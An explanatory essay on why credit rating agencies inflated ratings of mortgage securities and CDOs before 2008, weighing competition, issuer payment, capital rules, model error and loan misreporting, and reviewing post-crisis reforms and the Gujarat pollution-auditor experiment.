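The Justice Department and several states reached settlements with both companies over their ratings of RMBS and CDOs:

| | S&P, February 2015 | Moody's, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total payment | $1.375 billion | $863.8 million |
| Federal civil penalty | $687.5 million | $437.5 million |
| Payments to states and the District of Columbia | $687.5 million | $426.3 million |
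| Number of states, besides the District of Columbia | 19 | 21 |

S&P's parent also agreed to pay $125 million to CalPERS, California's public pension fund, over ratings of three investment vehicles, according to McGraw Hill Financial (2015).

S&P acknowledged that commercial concerns had affected the testing and release of its CDO model, and that it had kept rating CDOs without adjusting for the downgrades its staff expected. Moody's acknowledged using a looser Aaa standard than it had published.

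Moody's also acknowledged a problem in its RMBS ratings that had no clear connection with competition. It told investors that its ratings reflected expected losses, but from 2001 it used a tool that did not calculate those losses for tranches below Aaa. The tool was supposed to reproduce the results of an older model that did calculate them. In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that a first check had found the ratings "4 notches off".

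Neither company admitted breaking the law. McGraw Hill Financial said its settlement contained no findings of violations, and that the parties settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of further litigation. Moody's (2017) said it had not admitted liability and stood behind the integrity of its ratings and methods. The evidence was not tested at trial in either case.

The government described the admissions more strongly than the agreed facts justify. In the Justice Department's announcement, Attorney General Eric Holder said S&P had admitted that its executives complained that the company refused to downgrade securities because it feared losing business. S&P had acknowledged only that, according to colleagues, its head of surveillance had made such complaints. Even so, the agreed facts are more reliable than most other documents, because each company had lawyers and a strong interest in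 removing anything false.

### How representative the documents are

The agencies' main defence is that they misjudged the housing market honestly. Nicolas Weill, who led Moody's monitoring of RMBS in 2007, told the Commission that Moody's believed early that year that these securities had enough protection (*Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, 2010). S&P's internal warnings don't disprove his account, since they came from another company. Both agencies' codes of conduct barred business relationships from influencing ratings, but the codes are a weak defence where managers discussed criteria and market share together.

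A more serious difficulty is that investigators chose which documents to publish. The SEC had access to more than two million emails and other internal messages, according to the trade-press article *A cattle market?*. If clients pressed an agency 100 times to loosen its criteria, investigators might publish the same five damaging email chains whether it gave way five times or 95, because they could pick the most striking examples. The published emails would then not show how often the agency gave way.

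Some published messages also look worse in extracts than in full. In one email in the Senate subcommittee's report, an S&P employee compared the spreading mortgage crisis to a hurricane approaching from Florida, and wrote that it might hit with full force or that S&P might "escape without severe damage". This worried guess doesn't show that S&P's staff knew its ratings were wrong.

There is no comparable collection of cases where analysts refused a bank's request and kept the deal, or where managers accepted the loss of a client. The lost Mizuho deal is a partial exception, and S&P's decision not to adopt its manager's default table may be another. Without a full list of such cases, nobody can calculate how often pressure worked. Griffin and colleagues' data are a better guide to frequency because they cover CDOs whether or not anyone complained about the rating by email.

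## Explanations that do not depend on competition

Most of the failed ratings might have been too high even if no agency had feared losing a client, although some managers at Moody's and S&P did relax criteria to keep business. Calomiris's *The Debasement of Ratings* distinguishes inflated ratings, which an agency deliberately sets too high, from low-quality ratings, which rest on flawed measures of risk. The agencies may have made honest mistakes about the risk, responded to rules that rewarded high grades, or relied on false data about the loans. There is also evidence that AAA mortgage securities were safer than their reputation suggests.

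### Small errors in a pool of pools

In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) argue that mistakes too small to matter for a corporate bond could make a CDO's rating badly wrong. They start with two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. A senior claim on the pair fails only if both bonds default, and a junior claim fails if either does. They then pool two junior claims from separate pairs and issue a new senior claim on them, which fails only if both do. The table adds two cases in which an agency has misjudged the bonds.

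| Chance of failure | Bonds default 10% of the time, independently | Bonds default 20% of the time, independently | Bonds default 10% of the time, always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Senior claim on two bonds | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Junior claim on two bonds | 19% | 36% | 10% |
| Senior claim on two junior claims | 3.6% | 13% | 10% |

If the bonds are twice as risky as the agency thought, the senior claim on two bonds is four times as risky.

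Coval and colleagues then simulate 40 CDOs, each holding 100 bonds with a 5% chance of default within five years. Investors recover half the value of a bond that defaults. The correlation between defaults is 0.2 within each CDO and zero between CDOs. In each CDO, a junior tranche takes the first 6% of losses, a mezzanine (middle) tranche takes the next 6%, and a senior tranche takes the rest. Another CDO, called a CDO-squared, buys the 40 mezzanine tranches and divides its losses in the same way. Under these assumptions, 94% of its notes qualify for AAA, although all the tranches it owns are rated BBB-.

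The next table shows the ratings the tranches would deserve if one assumption turned out to be wrong.

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Default probability 12.5% | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB- | B+ | CCC | CC | B+ |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | A+ | BBB- | BBB- |
| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | BBB- | Below the scale | Below the scale | C |
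| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B- | AAA |

If default probability rose from 5% to 7.5%, an ordinary bond would fall two notches, from BB+ to BB-, while the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared would fall nine notches.

CDOs backed by mortgage securities were in effect CDO-squareds, because they held the middle tranches of other deals. The simulation understates their risk because Coval and colleagues assume that separate pools fail independently, whereas a national fall in house prices damages every mortgage pool at once. If all 40 pools failed together, even the senior tranche of the CDO-squared would be little safer than the BBB- tranches backing it.

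At least one agency had barely allowed for a fall in national house prices, which went on to drop 31%. Coval and colleagues quote an investment manager's account of a March 2007 conference call in which Fitch said its model assumed that prices would keep rising at a low to mid single-digit percentage rate, as they had for 50 years. If prices stayed flat for a long time, the model would start to break down. If they fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period, it would "break down completely", and the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches.

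Fitch's openness on the call is hard to reconcile with deliberate deception. The agencies also had little history of subprime lending to learn from, since its annual volume grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. Banks that kept AAA tranches on their books evidently shared the agencies' confidence.

Even accurate ratings would not have prevented mass downgrades. Wojtowicz (2012), in *CDOs and the Financial Crisis*, shows that a CDO tranche can have the same overall chance of default as a corporate bond but be much more likely to fail in a recession. Downgrades alone therefore don't prove that the ratings were wrong, but this doesn't justify the AAA ratings given to CDOs of mortgage securities. S&P's standard for a AAA tranche allowed a 0.36% chance of default over ten years. If such tranches fail only when house prices slump nationally, that standard implies a slump in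 about one decade out of 280, which is hard to believe.

Honest error does not explain why S&P approved larger AAA tranches than its own model supported, or why it enlarged them more when Moody's model was more lenient. Better modelling might not have prevented the mispricing. *Model specification and collateralized debt obligation (mis)pricing* finds that more advanced correlation assumptions would have reduced the amount of AAA notes and helped predict downgrades, but explain only a modest part of the errors in CDO prices.

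### Rules that rewarded high ratings

Capital rules made a AAA rating valuable to banks and insurers whether or not it was accurate. In the model of Opp and colleagues, an agency normally gathers information and publishes informative ratings, even though issuers pay for them. If the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and sells high ratings.

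Suppose an agency can rate 100 securities, of which 50 are safe, and analysing each one costs 1. An accurate AAA rating is worth 3 to an issuer because of what it tells investors, plus *r* because of the capital it saves them. An agency that rates accurately sells 50 AAA ratings and earns

50 × (3 + *r*) − 100 = 50 + 50*r*

If the agency skips the analysis and rates everything AAA, its ratings give investors no information, but it can still sell 100 of them for *r* each because investors will pay for lower capital requirements. Inflating ratings is more profitable than doing the analysis when 100*r* exceeds 50 + 50*r*, which happens when *r* is greater than 1. This holds even if investors know the ratings are inflated and the agency has no competitors.

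*CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage* (Stanton and Wallace, 2012) looks for this effect in commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). US banks had to hold $8 of capital for every $100 of investment-grade CMBS until January 2002, when a rule adopted in 2001 cut the requirement to $1.60 for securities rated AAA or AA, but not for those rated BBB. After the change, yields on AAA and AA CMBS fell relative to yields on corporate bonds with the same ratings, but yields on lower-rated CMBS did not.

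Stanton and Wallace also find that subordination had become too low. They estimated the volatility of property prices from the terms of new loans and used it to simulate defaults. The median simulated loss over ten years was 7% of the pool, but BBB tranches issued from 2004 to 2007 had only 4.6% to 5.5% subordination. A typical BBB tranche would therefore have lost money in more than half of the simulations. If deals issued in 2005 had used the subordination levels of 2000, the senior bonds in most of them would have had no losses.

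The yield evidence shows that the rule increased demand for AAA securities, but it is weaker evidence that the rule caused agencies to give AAA ratings too freely. Subordination had been falling since 1997, five years before the rule took effect. Banks owned only about 8.5% of CMBS in 2007. Insurers owned about half, and their capital charge for AAA bonds did not change in 2002, although they already had a strong incentive to hold AAA securities instead of the underlying loans.

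Stanton and Wallace, who treat RMBS as unaffected by the rule, add that agencies were more likely to upgrade lower-rated CMBS to AA or AAA than to upgrade comparable RMBS. This gap was widest in 2001 and 2002 but insignificant in 2004 and 2005, when the incentive was still in place. The comparison is also weakened because the new capital rules tied banks' capital requirements for RMBS to ratings too.

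### What happened after 1975

Ratings became looser after the SEC created the NRSRO category in 1975 and shielded the three agencies from new rivals. This is another test of the effect of regulation, and it is harder to reconcile with the claim that competition is the main cause of rating inflation.

Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014), in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, find that regulation lowered the quality of ratings. They compared the corporate ratings Moody's had in place in May 1975 with those it gave from July 1975 to the end of 1978, and counted defaults up to the end of 1987. About 2.2% of the earlier group defaulted, and the rate was 4.3 percentage points higher for the later group. The gap was somewhat smaller between bonds with the same rating. In the published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, companies that Moody's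 rated Baa after the regulatory change were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade than those it had rated Baa before.

The earlier group includes bonds from companies that had already survived for years, which could make it look safer. When Behr and colleagues used only ratings that Moody's had assigned or changed in the 42 months before the rule, the difference in default rates fell to 2.8 points but remained significant. They also repeated the test with false dates before and after 1975 and found no significant change, which makes a gradual decline in standards less likely.

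S&P's switch to issuer-pays in 1974 might have put pressure on Moody's, but Behr and colleagues found no sign that Moody's became more lenient in the following 11 months. That is a short period in which to detect a response. Moody's had begun charging issuers in 1970, and the full effect of that change could also have been delayed.

The study is good evidence that an agency can loosen its standards even when no new competitor enters the market. In terms of the earlier inequality, the rule protected future profit but made it depend less on honest ratings.

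The study by Behr and colleagues is weaker evidence that more competitors would have stopped Moody's from inflating its ratings, because the SEC raised barriers to entry and increased demand for ratings at the same time, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Moody's also faced the same main competitors before and after 1975. Only the threat from new agencies changed, which is different from competition for market share among agencies that regulators have already approved.

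### False information about the loans

An agency with sound standards will still give bad ratings if it has bad data. Suppose a borrower buys a $200,000 house with a $160,000 mortgage. The loan appears to be 80% of the house's value. But if the borrower has also taken out an unreported second mortgage for the other $40,000, the borrower has no equity and a much stronger reason to default if prices fall.

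Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, compared what banks told investors about loans with a credit bureau's records. They looked for hidden second mortgages and for buyers who falsely claimed they would live in the house. Between 7% and 14% of loans came with false information about the borrower's equity, and these loans defaulted at a 70% higher rate than similar loans. The problem affected securities from every reputable bank in the market.

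In *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, Griffin and Maturana (2016) also counted inflated property appraisals. About 48% of loans had at least one of the three problems, and those loans were 51% more likely to become delinquent.

Suppose 20% of the accurately described loans in a pool default. If one loan in ten is misreported and defaults 70% more often, the pool's default rate is 21.4%. If 48% are misreported and default 51% more often, the rate is about 25%, a quarter higher than expected from the reported data. In the simulation by Coval and colleagues, defaults had to be 50% higher than expected to reduce a AAA tranche of a CDO-squared to BBB-, so false data could have caused much of the damage but not all of it.

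But this calculation may overstate how far misreporting misled the agencies. They estimated their models from the performance of past loans, and some of the borrowers on those loans had lied too. If the share of misreported loans had stayed constant, the models would already have allowed for the extra defaults. Misreporting would have made the forecasts too optimistic only if it had become more common or had begun to raise defaults by more than before.

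Economists also disagree about the measurements. The Atlanta Fed (2013) pointed out that second mortgages were just as likely to appear only in the data given to investors as only in the credit bureau's records, so some apparent lies may be matching errors. It thought the public property records that Griffin and Maturana used were much cleaner. *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (Atlanta Fed, 2013) argued that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions.

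It is also unclear who was deceiving whom, though the result for the agencies was the same. Piskorski and colleagues think the false information probably entered late, on the way from the lender to the investor. Yavas and Zhu (2024), in *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages*, find that records missed more than 40% of second mortgages even on loans that lenders had kept, and conclude that the misreporting happened early, while lenders were making the loans.

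False data may also have contributed to the agencies' faulty house price forecasts. Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Did dubious mortgage origination practices distort house prices?*, found that prices in ZIP codes with many lenders that misreported information rose 75% more than elsewhere from 2003 to 2006 and then fell 90% more from 2007 to 2012. Easy credit to risky borrowers would have pushed up prices, and rising prices would have kept defaults low enough for the agencies' models to look accurate.

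Misreporting cannot explain why rating standards fell for commercial mortgages, where Stanton and Wallace found no sign of similar fraud and little change in the loans. It also does not explain why a simple model using the same kind of home loan data as the agencies predicted early defaults better than their ratings did.

### How much AAA investors lost

If AAA mortgage securities mostly paid what they promised, there may be less rating inflation to explain. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig put the average loss on AAA RMBS at 2.3%. *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, reports their finding that AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages had lost only 0.42% of their principal by December 2013, compared with 2.2% for those backed by prime mortgages. The NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* puts total losses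 on private RMBS of all ratings at less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of their value before the crisis.

A loss of 0.42% is $4,200 per $1 million, slightly more than Moody's five-year benchmark for A3, which is six notches below Aaa. But after such a severe housing crash, it is difficult to call those ratings a disaster. The subprime label was a poor guide to which AAA securities would fail, because subprime deals had much larger cushions against losses than prime or Alt-A deals.

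These results do not extend to CDOs, because of the order in which tranches take losses. Suppose many mortgage deals each have an AAA tranche with 20% subordination beneath it and a BBB tranche that absorbs losses between 4% and 7% of the pool. If every pool loses 3%, neither tranche takes a loss. If every pool loses 15%, the AAA tranches still take no loss, but the BBB tranches are worthless, so even the AAA tranche of a CDO that owns only those BBB tranches is wiped out.

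Coval and colleagues report that an index of BBB subprime securities from early 2007 fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. The same housing slump could therefore cause small losses on AAA RMBS and ruin AAA CDOs built from such BBB securities.

Ospina and Uhlig's evidence indicates that the failures were mainly in the lower tranches of mortgage deals and the CDOs built from them. This makes it harder to blame competition for a general collapse of AAA ratings. But the best evidence that Moody's and S&P responded to each other also comes from CDOs, so the low losses on AAA RMBS do not rule out competition as a cause of the worst rating failures.

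### Whether a single rater would have made the same errors

Only a strict version of the honest-error account rules out competition as a cause. It assumes that each agency followed its own analysis regardless of what the others did, and S&P's adjustments to its CDO ratings contradict that. The other explanations are compatible with competition, and some would make competition more harmful.

Uncertainty about correlation, for example, would have given banks room to shop for a higher rating. In the simulation, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 takes the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared from AAA to B+. Subprime lending had so little history that an honest analyst could have defended either number. A bank choosing between two agencies would prefer the one that used 0.2, and the stricter agency would have no data to prove that number wrong. Capital rules made the AAA rating more valuable.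 False loan data created a similar problem, because an agency that insisted on checking loan files would have added cost and delay, giving banks a reason to go elsewhere.

A monopoly agency paid by issuers would have had the same short history of house prices, the same false data and the same capital rules. It would also have had some reason to be lenient. Banks create CDOs only when the AAA tranche is large enough to make the deal profitable, so an agency that was too strict would have lost fees even without a competitor. But it would have had no other agency's model to match, and no reason to worry, as Moody's did in 2004, that its Aaa standard would make it uncompetitive.

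The CDO data give a rough estimate of that difference. Where Moody's model was more lenient, the gap between the two agencies' models was typically six points, and S&P made up about 70% of it. Matching Moody's therefore added about four points to the AAA tranche of such a deal. Suppose this raised the tranche from 72% of a CDO to 76%. If the pool lost 26% of its value, holders of the larger tranche would lose 2.6% of their money, and holders of the smaller one would lose nothing. If the pool lost 80%, as a pool of BBB mortgage tranches easily could, they would lose 74% with the larger tranche and 72% with the smaller.

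On this estimate, a monopolist that shared the agencies' view of house prices would have given AAA ratings to mortgage CDOs that failed almost as badly. Competition could have had a larger effect through the rating models. S&P delayed a new CDO model after a bank compared its results with those of Moody's and Fitch, and a monopolist would not have faced that comparison. If the monopolist had therefore used much higher default probabilities or correlations, many mortgage CDOs would have been unprofitable to create, though nobody has estimated how many.

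## What changed when someone else paid or chose

Even without competitors, an agency would have had a reason to please the issuers that paid it. To separate this incentive from the effect of competition, researchers need cases where the payer changed but the competitors did not, or where a new competitor did not depend on issuers for its income. The history of bond ratings has one of each. An experiment in India went further by no longer letting companies choose or pay their own pollution auditors.

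### S&P's switch in 1974

Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970, but S&P charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P's switch, Moody's gave the higher ratings. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

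Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which lowered a bond's yield by roughly 10 basis points. This saved an issuer $51,000 a year, which implies a typical issue of about $51 million. If a category means a whole letter grade, the rise was about 0.6 notches, twice what Becker and Milbourn's main estimate implies for an industry where Fitch's share grew from 10% to 33%.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring in larger fees or bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

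*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favourable explanation for higher ratings. Companies may share more private information with agencies they hire, so the ratings could be better informed. In this study, more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. After these agencies began charging issuers, their default predictions also became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies.

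Leniency and better information are hard to separate as explanations for the higher ratings of weaker companies, because these companies gain most from a lenient rating and private information about them is also most useful. Better information does not explain as easily why ratings rose mainly where fees were high. The switch is therefore good evidence that issuer payment raised S&P's ratings without any new competitor, but weaker evidence that it made them less accurate.

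### A competitor paid by investors

Egan-Jones, a small agency founded in 1995, sold its ratings to investors. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, Xia (2014) studied how S&P responded when Egan-Jones began rating companies that S&P already covered. According to a CFA Institute summary, the data cover 588 companies from 1999 to 2011.

Xia estimated each company's probability of default from a standard model and measured how closely S&P's ratings followed it. After Egan-Jones began covering a company, S&P's ratings responded about three times as strongly to changes in this probability. In the three days around an announcement, investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades than before, but not significantly more strongly to its upgrades. S&P seemed to respond only when Egan-Jones had given the lower rating, so it was not simply copying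 its competitor.

Becker and Milbourn found the opposite when Fitch expanded, which gave issuers another agency to hire. Egan-Jones did not give issuers that option, but it gave investors a second opinion that could embarrass S&P. In the earlier inequality, this raised the probability that investors would detect an inflated rating.

However, Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random. It may have started covering a company when investors were becoming worried about it, and S&P's analysts could have been paying closer attention for the same reason. S&P's ratings could also have improved partly because it had better information. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* finds that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings.

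### Whether investor-paid ratings were better

Evidence on Egan-Jones's own ratings is mixed. Griffin and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia that found Egan-Jones's ratings superior to issuer-paid ones. But Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that neither investor-paid nor issuer-paid ratings were consistently stricter or more accurate. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Issuers paid both S&P and Fitch, so who paid cannot by itself explain this ranking.

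Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often than S&P and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once. This helps investors who want early warning, but frequent changes are a nuisance for those who must sell a bond whenever its rating falls below a set level. The comparison may also understate the benefit of having investors pay for ratings, because, if Xia is right, S&P's accuracy was partly due to Egan-Jones covering the same companies.

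Investors can want inflated ratings too, to support the price of bonds they own or to satisfy regulators. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which is consistent with helping clients get around capital rules. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings were biased towards their client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were better able to scrutinize the rating.

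In the model in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019), investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but cannot take over the market, partly because some investors benefit from the research without paying for it. The old rating manuals had much the same problem once people could photocopy them.

### What became of the investor-paid agencies

After the crisis, several agencies that had relied on subscribers' fees moved towards charging issuers. Hamilton (2011) reports that the SEC found two of the three remaining subscriber-paid agencies doing so, apparently to rate asset-backed securities. The predecessors of KBRA and Morningstar's rating agency had also charged subscribers. Under new owners, both sought fees from issuers to compete with the large agencies in structured finance.

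Investors still generally pay for Egan-Jones's ratings, according to The Real Deal (2025). But the firm has moved heavily into the private ratings that insurers use for their investments. Bloomberg's *A New Ratings Game* (2025) reports that Egan-Jones graded more than 3,000 private credit investments in 2024 with about 20 analysts, or roughly three a week for each analyst.

Most research on Egan-Jones concerns its ratings of public companies, which many subscribers could compare with S&P's. Few outsiders can check a private rating, and an insurer that wants a lower capital charge has much the same reason as an issuer to prefer a generous one.

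In 2022 the SEC found that Egan-Jones had broken conflict-of-interest rules, including by continuing to rate a client that had provided at least 10% of its revenue. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reports that SEC lawyers were investigating whether executives had improperly influenced ratings for commercial reasons. According to Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Whistleblower Builds Private-Credit Rater of His Own* (2025), former chief risk officer Michael Brawer alleges that the firm pressed analysts to change ratings to win clients, which the firm denies.

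In August 2026 the SEC rejected Egan-Jones's application to have its ratings of asset-backed and government securities recognized again, 13 years after revoking its registration for both. The decision did not affect the firm's recognition for rating companies, insurers and financial institutions, according to Egan-Jones (2026). This history suggests that an agency paid by investors can face commercial pressure similar to that on one paid by issuers, though it does not prove that the firm's ratings were too high.

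### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest causal evidence comes from outside finance. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 factories.

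As safeguards, the old system let the regulator strike off dishonest auditors and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
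2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

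Near the end of the second year, engineers also made unannounced measurements at factories in both groups. The table compares these measurements with the auditors' reports.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that engineers found in that range | 19% | 14% |
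| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the engineers found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

More accurate reports also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system than at those in the comparison group. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Part of the difference comes from a few comparison factories with extremely high readings, and it falls to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations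 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings.

Factories were assigned to the reformed system at random, so the results, unlike those of the Fitch studies, do not depend on controls for unmeasured differences. The engineers measured what the auditors should have found, whereas a bond's true risk may stay unknown for years. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the factory had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest auditors.

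### How far the experiment applies to ratings

The experiment tested several reforms together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose or paid the auditor. Back-checks or higher pay may have mattered as much. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The reforms also ended competition for clients and payment by clients at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of those two changes.

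Engineers can check a pollution auditor's work by repeating the measurement within days, but a rating agency forecasts losses over several years. The nearest equivalent for a CDO would be for a second team to rate the same pool without knowing the first team's result, much as S&P's surveillance department did when it chose its own assumptions soon after the initial rating. This could expose an analyst who had stretched the rules for a client, but not an error that both teams shared, such as the belief that national house prices would not fall.

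Gujarat also had dozens of small audit firms with little reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in concentrated markets, although they think the recent American record shows it is not enough without oversight. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and the same reasoning would apply to rating complicated securities.

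### Rules on conflicts and disclosure

Reforms after 2008 mostly left issuers free to choose and pay their agencies. The main American rule on conflicts of interest is the SEC's Rule 17g-5, which dates from 2007. It requires agencies to disclose and manage some conflicts and bans others. For example, an agency may not issue or maintain a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous financial year.

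This ban rarely matters to the largest agencies, which have many clients, but it matters far more to small ones. The SEC has therefore had to weigh the ban against its aim of encouraging competition. It gave KBRA an exemption in 2011 and Morningstar's agency one in 2012, then extended each twice, because both agencies depended on a few clients for their work rating commercial mortgage securities. The SEC thus relaxed a protection against client pressure so that new competitors could enter a market where newcomers went on to give higher ratings than the established agencies.

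The SEC (2026) refused Egan-Jones a similar exemption in March. An insurer had requested so many extra ratings in late 2025 that it was likely to provide more than 10% of Egan-Jones's revenue. The SEC noted that other investors could see KBRA's and Morningstar's ratings of commercial mortgage deals, and that other agencies had often rated the same deals. Outsiders usually cannot see Egan-Jones's private ratings, the SEC said.

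Banks could once block an unwelcome rating of a structured deal by withholding data, which another part of Rule 17g-5 has addressed since 2010. The bank must post whatever it gives the agency it hires on a protected website, where other recognized agencies can use it to publish their own ratings. But the issuer doesn't pay those other agencies, so they have little reason to do the work. The SEC has also repeatedly granted exemptions from this requirement, as its list of *NRSRO Orders and Notices* shows. GlobalCapital's *SEC ratings watchdog floats reassessing rule 17g-5* reports that the head of the SEC's ratings office has hinted at reviewing whether the rule works.

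The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law of 2010, also removed an exemption that had let companies give rating agencies information they had not made public. Oxford Business Law Blog's *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) describes a study of ratings from 2006 to 2014 in which, after the change, downgrades became more likely to follow earnings announcements. Agencies may therefore have relied more on public information, although they said they expected little effect on their access to companies' private data. If the change did reduce that access, it weakened one of the few advantages of having issuers pay for ratings.

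### Proposals to assign or rotate agencies

In May 2010 the Senate approved a reform that resembled part of the Gujarat experiment. Under the amendment, proposed by Senator Al Franken, a board would have chosen the agency that gave a structured security its initial rating. Issuers would still have paid, but they could no longer have rewarded a lenient agency by hiring it for the next deal's initial rating. In the final Dodd-Frank Act, Congress instead told the SEC to study the idea.

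SEC staff published the study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion as the next step. In April 2013, Griffin and colleagues noted that some observers already expected little reform. The SEC held the discussion that May but did not adopt an assignment system.

If a ratings board assigned deals to agencies, an agency would earn almost nothing extra by inflating a rating. But like upfront fees, assignment would give an agency little reason to work hard at the analysis unless more accurate ratings brought it more deals. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, likewise argues that removing the incentive to inflate would not by itself make ratings accurate. The Gujarat reform dealt with this problem through back-checks and bonuses. A ratings board could send more deals to agencies with better records, but it takes years of defaults to show which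 agencies those are.

The European Union's Regulation 462/2013 requires rotation among rating agencies only for re-securitizations, which are securities built from tranches of other securitizations. An agency may rate new re-securitizations with assets from the same originator for up to four years. It must then stop for as long as its contract lasted, up to four years. The rule exempts small agencies. The EU also requires issuers of structured securities to obtain ratings from at least two agencies.

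Rotation gives an agency less reason to please a client, because the relationship has to end. But the client still chooses the next agency, so a reputation for leniency can still win business. Gujarat's auditors were already subject to a three-year rotation limit when they were falsifying many of their reports. The European rotation rule applies to re-securitizations, and it has hardly been tested because a 2017 regulation banned most new ones.

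### Whether greater liability improved ratings

Dodd-Frank also exposed agencies to more legal and regulatory penalties for bad ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found no evidence that this made corporate bond ratings more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that did not go on to default. Their downgrades also gave investors less information.

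Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015) reports the size of these changes in data from 2006 to 2012. After the law, agencies rated bonds as speculative 20% more often and gave nearly twice as many false warnings. Stock and bond prices fell about half as much after a downgrade as they had before the law.

Dimitrov and colleagues think agencies were protecting their reputations. Giving a sound company a low rating may annoy the company, but it is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit or a Senate hearing. The changes were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which fits Becker and Milbourn's view that Moody's and S&P cared more about their reputations where they faced less competition. This finding also complicates the case for less competition, because agencies protected their reputations with excessive caution instead of better analysis.

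The findings are harder to interpret because the law came between the financial crisis and a recovery. Fewer companies default in a recovery, so a low rating is more likely to look like a false warning even if standards have not changed. The researchers report that the business cycle does not explain their results, but the law applied to every US agency at once, so they had no unaffected American ratings for comparison.

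Excessive caution in ratings is also harmful. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that, after the law, companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less than similar companies without ratings, apparently because they feared a further downgrade.

Huang, Svec and Wu (2019), in *Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings*, found that companies also became less likely to seek a third rating, usually from Fitch, after Dodd-Frank told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. Investors also reacted less to the third ratings that companies did obtain. This is what one would expect if companies had bought Fitch's ratings mainly to qualify as investment grade.

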